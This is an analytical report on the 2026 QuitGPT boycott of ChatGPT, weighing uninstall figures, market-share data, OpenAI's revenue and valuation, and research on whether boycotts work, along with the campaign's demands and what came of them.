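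The baseline usually given with the 295 percent figure is also confusing. Lee contrasts the figure with an average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month. That 9 percent is an average of day-to-day changes in the number of uninstalls, not the share of users who deleted the app each day. Uninstalls cannot have grown steadily at that rate, because they would have multiplied thirteenfold in 30 days. Daily changes can average well above zero without any overall growth. For example, if uninstalls rise by 50 percent and then fall by a third, they return to their starting level, but the two changes average about 8 percent. The 200 percent figure is more useful because it compares one level with another.

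Uninstalls were still rising on March 3, when Lee's data end, so it isn't clear how long the surge lasted. QuitGPT's organizers claimed in *Raving Against the Machine*, without giving a source, that uninstalls had increased by "almost 600%," twice Lee's figure. But their spokesperson acknowledged to The New Arab that it was impossible to say exactly whether the campaign had played a part.

Other measures changed less. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. The number of Americans using the app also fell, but part of that drop was probably the normal weekend lull, since by Lee's figures daily users were only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. On Monday, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose 3 percent.

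Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. On March 2, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's downloads had already jumped 37 percent on Friday as news spread that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's stand probably drew some of the new users, whatever they thought of OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. But Claude's gain lasted beyond the weekend. PPC Land (2026) reported, from Comscore data, that its US desktop visitors more than doubled between February and March, to 2.66 million.

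### Users, subscribers and revenue

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27. It expected January and February, when QuitGPT was campaigning mainly about the donations, to be its best months ever for new subscribers. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers had cancelled, so the boycott could still have led some to cancel.

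OpenAI did worse in the spring. It missed several monthly sales targets and was still struggling with subscriber defections, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). That is the closest thing to inside evidence that cancellations worried the company. But the people who described the missed sales targets linked them to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses. OpenAI had also missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, before the boycott began.

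By the summer, OpenAI was close to its goal of a billion ChatGPT users, as The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* still put paying subscribers at "over 50 million," the same round number as in February. That figure is too rough to show whether the number of subscribers had grown by several million, stayed the same, or fallen by a few hundred thousand.

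OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up nearly 50 percent from the second and almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth then stalled, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Annualized revenue (a recent period's sales extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and 20 percent below the company's target. The Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model.

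The timing also makes the boycott an unlikely cause of the slowdown. Revenue grew quickly in the months after the campaign's most publicized weeks and stalled half a year later. But these are leaked numbers from a private company, and they are too coarse to rule out a modest loss.

### What 200,000 cancellations would cost

The organizers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 people to cancel their subscriptions, and that this reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, so the organizers are assuming that each dollar of lost annual revenue lowers the company's value by about $31.

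OpenAI's investors accepted a multiple higher than 31. In February they valued the company at $730 billion, about 56 times its 2025 revenue, which MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* gives as $13.1 billion. But investors pay such prices because they expect revenue to grow enormously. Losing a dollar of revenue from a customer lowers OpenAI's value by $31 only if its future revenue shrinks in proportion. If the customer returns in the summer, or someone else signs up who otherwise wouldn't have, the effect is close to nothing.

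The $48 million is also a generous estimate of the revenue lost from 200,000 cancellations, because it assumes that all of these people would otherwise have paid for another year. Subscribers regularly leave for other reasons. If a hypothetical 2 percent of 50 million subscribers cancelled in an ordinary month, a million people would leave, and some of them would now give politics as their reason.

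Even if the $48 million figure is accurate, it was less than 0.4 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. At its November 2026 revenue rate, the company took in that much in under nine hours. The $1.5 billion was 0.2 percent of the February valuation, and by November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has since struggled to complete that round, but a $1.5 billion change would be too small to distinguish from other movements in the valuation.

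The MediaPost columnist, who had also cancelled a subscription, reported a much higher figure of 1.5 million cancelled paid subscriptions. That would have cost OpenAI $360 million a year, nearly 3 percent of its 2025 revenue. But 1.5 million was QuitGPT's public total at the start of March, which included people who had only signed up or shared a post. The organizers' later estimate is less than a seventh of that.

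### The fall in market share

The claim that ChatGPT's market share fell from 87 percent to 65 percent is based on estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb, which cover visits to AI chatbots' websites, not subscriptions or revenue. The estimates are sound, but most of the fall happened before the public knew about the Brockmans' donations.

| Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
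| Late December 2024 | 87.2% | 5.4% | Not given |
| December 25, 2025 | 68% | 18.2% | About 2% |
| January 16, 2026 | 64.6% | 22% | About 2% |
| About March 2026 | 56.7% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| May 26, 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*, and the January figures for ChatGPT and Gemini come from PPC Land (2026). MAGA Inc.'s filing became public on January 2. By then ChatGPT had lost about 19 percentage points of market share in a year, and QuitGPT's organizers had chosen it as a target partly because its share was already falling.

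The later rows are more favorable to the boycotters. ChatGPT lost about eight points between mid-January and March, after losing fewer than two a month in 2025. QuitGPT launched during that period, which probably also included the Pentagon agreement. (PPC Land also describes the March reading as three months before the May 26 one, which could put it just before the agreement.) Claude and Gemini each gained roughly half of what ChatGPT lost. QuitGPT recommended both, so we can't tell from the split why people switched. But Gemini had already gained almost 13 points in 2025, when there was no boycott.

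ChatGPT's share also fell among phone apps, from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia reported in Fortune (2026). Elon Musk's Grok made one of the largest gains, rising from 1.6 to 15.2 percent. Hardly anyone leaving ChatGPT over donations to Trump would have switched to Grok, and QuitGPT tells its supporters not to.

ChatGPT can also lose market share without losing users. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) reports that visits to AI websites grew 70 percent in the year to May 2026. ChatGPT's share fell from about 76 to 53 percent over roughly the same period. Together, these figures imply that ChatGPT's traffic still grew by roughly 17 percent, although the calculation mixes a yearly average with two snapshots.

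News coverage often credited the boycott for the trend. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* attributed part of a decline to QuitGPT in its headline, using data on which chatbots send people to other websites. Ubergizmo (2026) put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of AI assistant users in late May and mentioned the boycott alongside OpenAI's shift away from consumer products. Neither the referral data nor the user share shows why people left ChatGPT.

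### Separating the donations from the Pentagon agreement

Lee's data offer one way to separate the effects of the two grievances. Lee's 30-day baseline ran from January 28 to February 27, almost exactly the period when QuitGPT was campaigning about the donations and before the agreement. The baseline therefore already includes any effect the donations had on uninstalls in those weeks, and the surge was an increase over that level. US downloads of ChatGPT rose by an average of 2 percent a day over the same 30 days.

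The donations alone did not cause a visible loss of users, even though QuitGPT's posts about them reached millions of people. In mid-February, TechRadar reported about 17,000 sign-ups on the campaign's website, and all of those people could have cancelled without noticeably changing OpenAI's totals.

The donations may still have contributed to what happened at the end of the month. Someone annoyed about MAGA Inc. in early February may have needed a second reason to bother switching, and QuitGPT already had an audience and instructions ready when the agreement was announced. An exit survey asking subscribers why they left and when they first thought of leaving would help separate the two causes. OpenAI may have such data but has not published any.

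### What research on boycotts predicts

The typical boycott has little impact on revenue, according to Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, he said this is partly because people keep buying out of habit and partly because many boycotters were never customers. He found that the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it gets, ahead of how many people sign a petition or stop buying.

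*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) distinguishes two ways of hurting a company. "Market disruption" reduces its ability to obtain money and other resources, which King measured by the fall in its share price. "Mediated disruption" damages its image through third parties such as newspapers. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought boycotts more coverage but had no direct effect on the share price. Continuing coverage, however, led to further falls in the share price.

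*Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School, 2011) describes a study of 133 corporate boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005. Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. About a quarter of the boycotts won some concession. The study included only boycotts that had caught the attention of major newspapers, so the success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower. An earlier study of 342 protests, described by BYU, likewise found that the amount of coverage affected share prices but the size of the protest did not.

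Much of this fits QuitGPT. Film stars supported it, a protest of about three dozen people drew national reporters, and the boycott got a lot of press coverage, while any loss of sales was too small to detect. King also found in 2008 that coverage was more likely to win concessions from companies whose reputation had recently declined, and OpenAI was under criticism from several directions. Brockman's June message to staff was also about OpenAI's reputation, not its sales.

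Unlike the companies King studied, OpenAI has no public share price. A half-percent drop in its $730 billion valuation when the boycott began would have been a loss of $3.65 billion, more than twice what the organizers claim. But no market was pricing the company every day, so its executives did not see its value fall after a bad headline. That may change if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned.

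The research also concerns companies' decisions. Boycotted companies tend to cut their campaign contributions, and politicians tend to refund more of the contributions those companies make, but the contributions at issue here came from the Brockmans rather than OpenAI. Pressure on OpenAI's reputation could reach Brockman only through colleagues, the press or his stake in the company. In King's study, formal organizations were better at getting press attention, but his data predate Instagram, where an informal group like QuitGPT could reach millions of people without newspaper coverage.

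### The sceptics and the organizers' reply

Alberto (2026) argued in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that the boycott was too small to matter. If 10 million people quit, far more than QuitGPT claimed at the time, and 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and $10 million a month. Over a year, that is $120 million, or 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. The people most likely to join a political boycott may be more likely than average to pay, but even if the paying share were four times as high, the loss would be below 2 percent.

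Alberto also applied a threshold from experiments by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority could overturn a group's convention once it reached about 25 percent of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people. Alberto acknowledged that the experiments tested social norms in small groups, not consumer products. The threshold is also a poor test of this boycott, because QuitGPT wanted to change what OpenAI's executives did and could succeed without most users leaving.

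The sociologist Dana Fisher told MIT Technology Review, in a remark quoted by the blog Live in the Future, that cancelled subscriptions rarely sway a company unless they reach "a critical mass." The blog argues that QuitGPT reached it, citing the ease of switching and the customers Anthropic gained. This is better evidence about the Pentagon dispute than about the donations.

Scott Galloway, whose parallel campaign joined forces with QuitGPT, made the strongest argument that even a small number of cancellations could hurt OpenAI. In a passage MediaPost quotes, he argued that technology companies are valued for subscription growth. If OpenAI were adding a million subscribers a month, 200,000 cancellations would offset a fifth of one month's growth, which sounds more serious than 0.4 percent of revenue. But investors would care only if the losses continued month after month, and OpenAI's later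 funding rounds suggest that they did not see a lasting problem.

QuitGPT's organizers put less weight on financial damage when they defend the boycott. They told Psst.org that pressure from the public and employees affects what AI companies do, and cited Altman's admission at a staff meeting that he had mishandled the Pentagon agreement. They also want to show other companies that customers can hold them accountable. A boycott could do that with little financial damage, provided that executives notice it and change something.

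### The demands and the results

QuitGPT's demands changed during 2026, and the protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in March added one of their own.

| Demand | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI executives stop all donations to Trump | No public commitment, and no known later gift from the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. |
| They stop all donations to Republicans (dropped by May) | No public commitment |
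| They stop donations to "Big Tech SuperPACs" | Brockman told staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future more "at this time," but promised nothing publicly |
| OpenAI refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans | Altman said the Pentagon contract would bar it |
| OpenAI refuses to allow lethal autonomous weapons | OpenAI said humans would stay responsible for the use of force, which is a weaker promise |
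| OpenAI makes a public, legally binding commitment on both uses | No known commitment beyond the contract with the Pentagon |
| Someone verifies that OpenAI has met the demands | No known outside verification |

The amendment to OpenAI's Pentagon contract is the result most clearly connected to public anger. Altman announced it within days and wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He was responding to a backlash much larger than QuitGPT, in which people could compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, but QuitGPT helped stir it up.

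QuitGPT got part of what it wanted on donations, though not the public commitment it had asked for. But OpenAI's employees are more likely than the boycotters to have influenced Brockman's decision about the second $25 million.

The organizers had also hoped to make other executives more reluctant to side with Trump. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has no subscriptions for customers to cancel, gave Leading the Future another $25 million in February and gave to MAGA Inc. again in March, when the boycott was at its most prominent.
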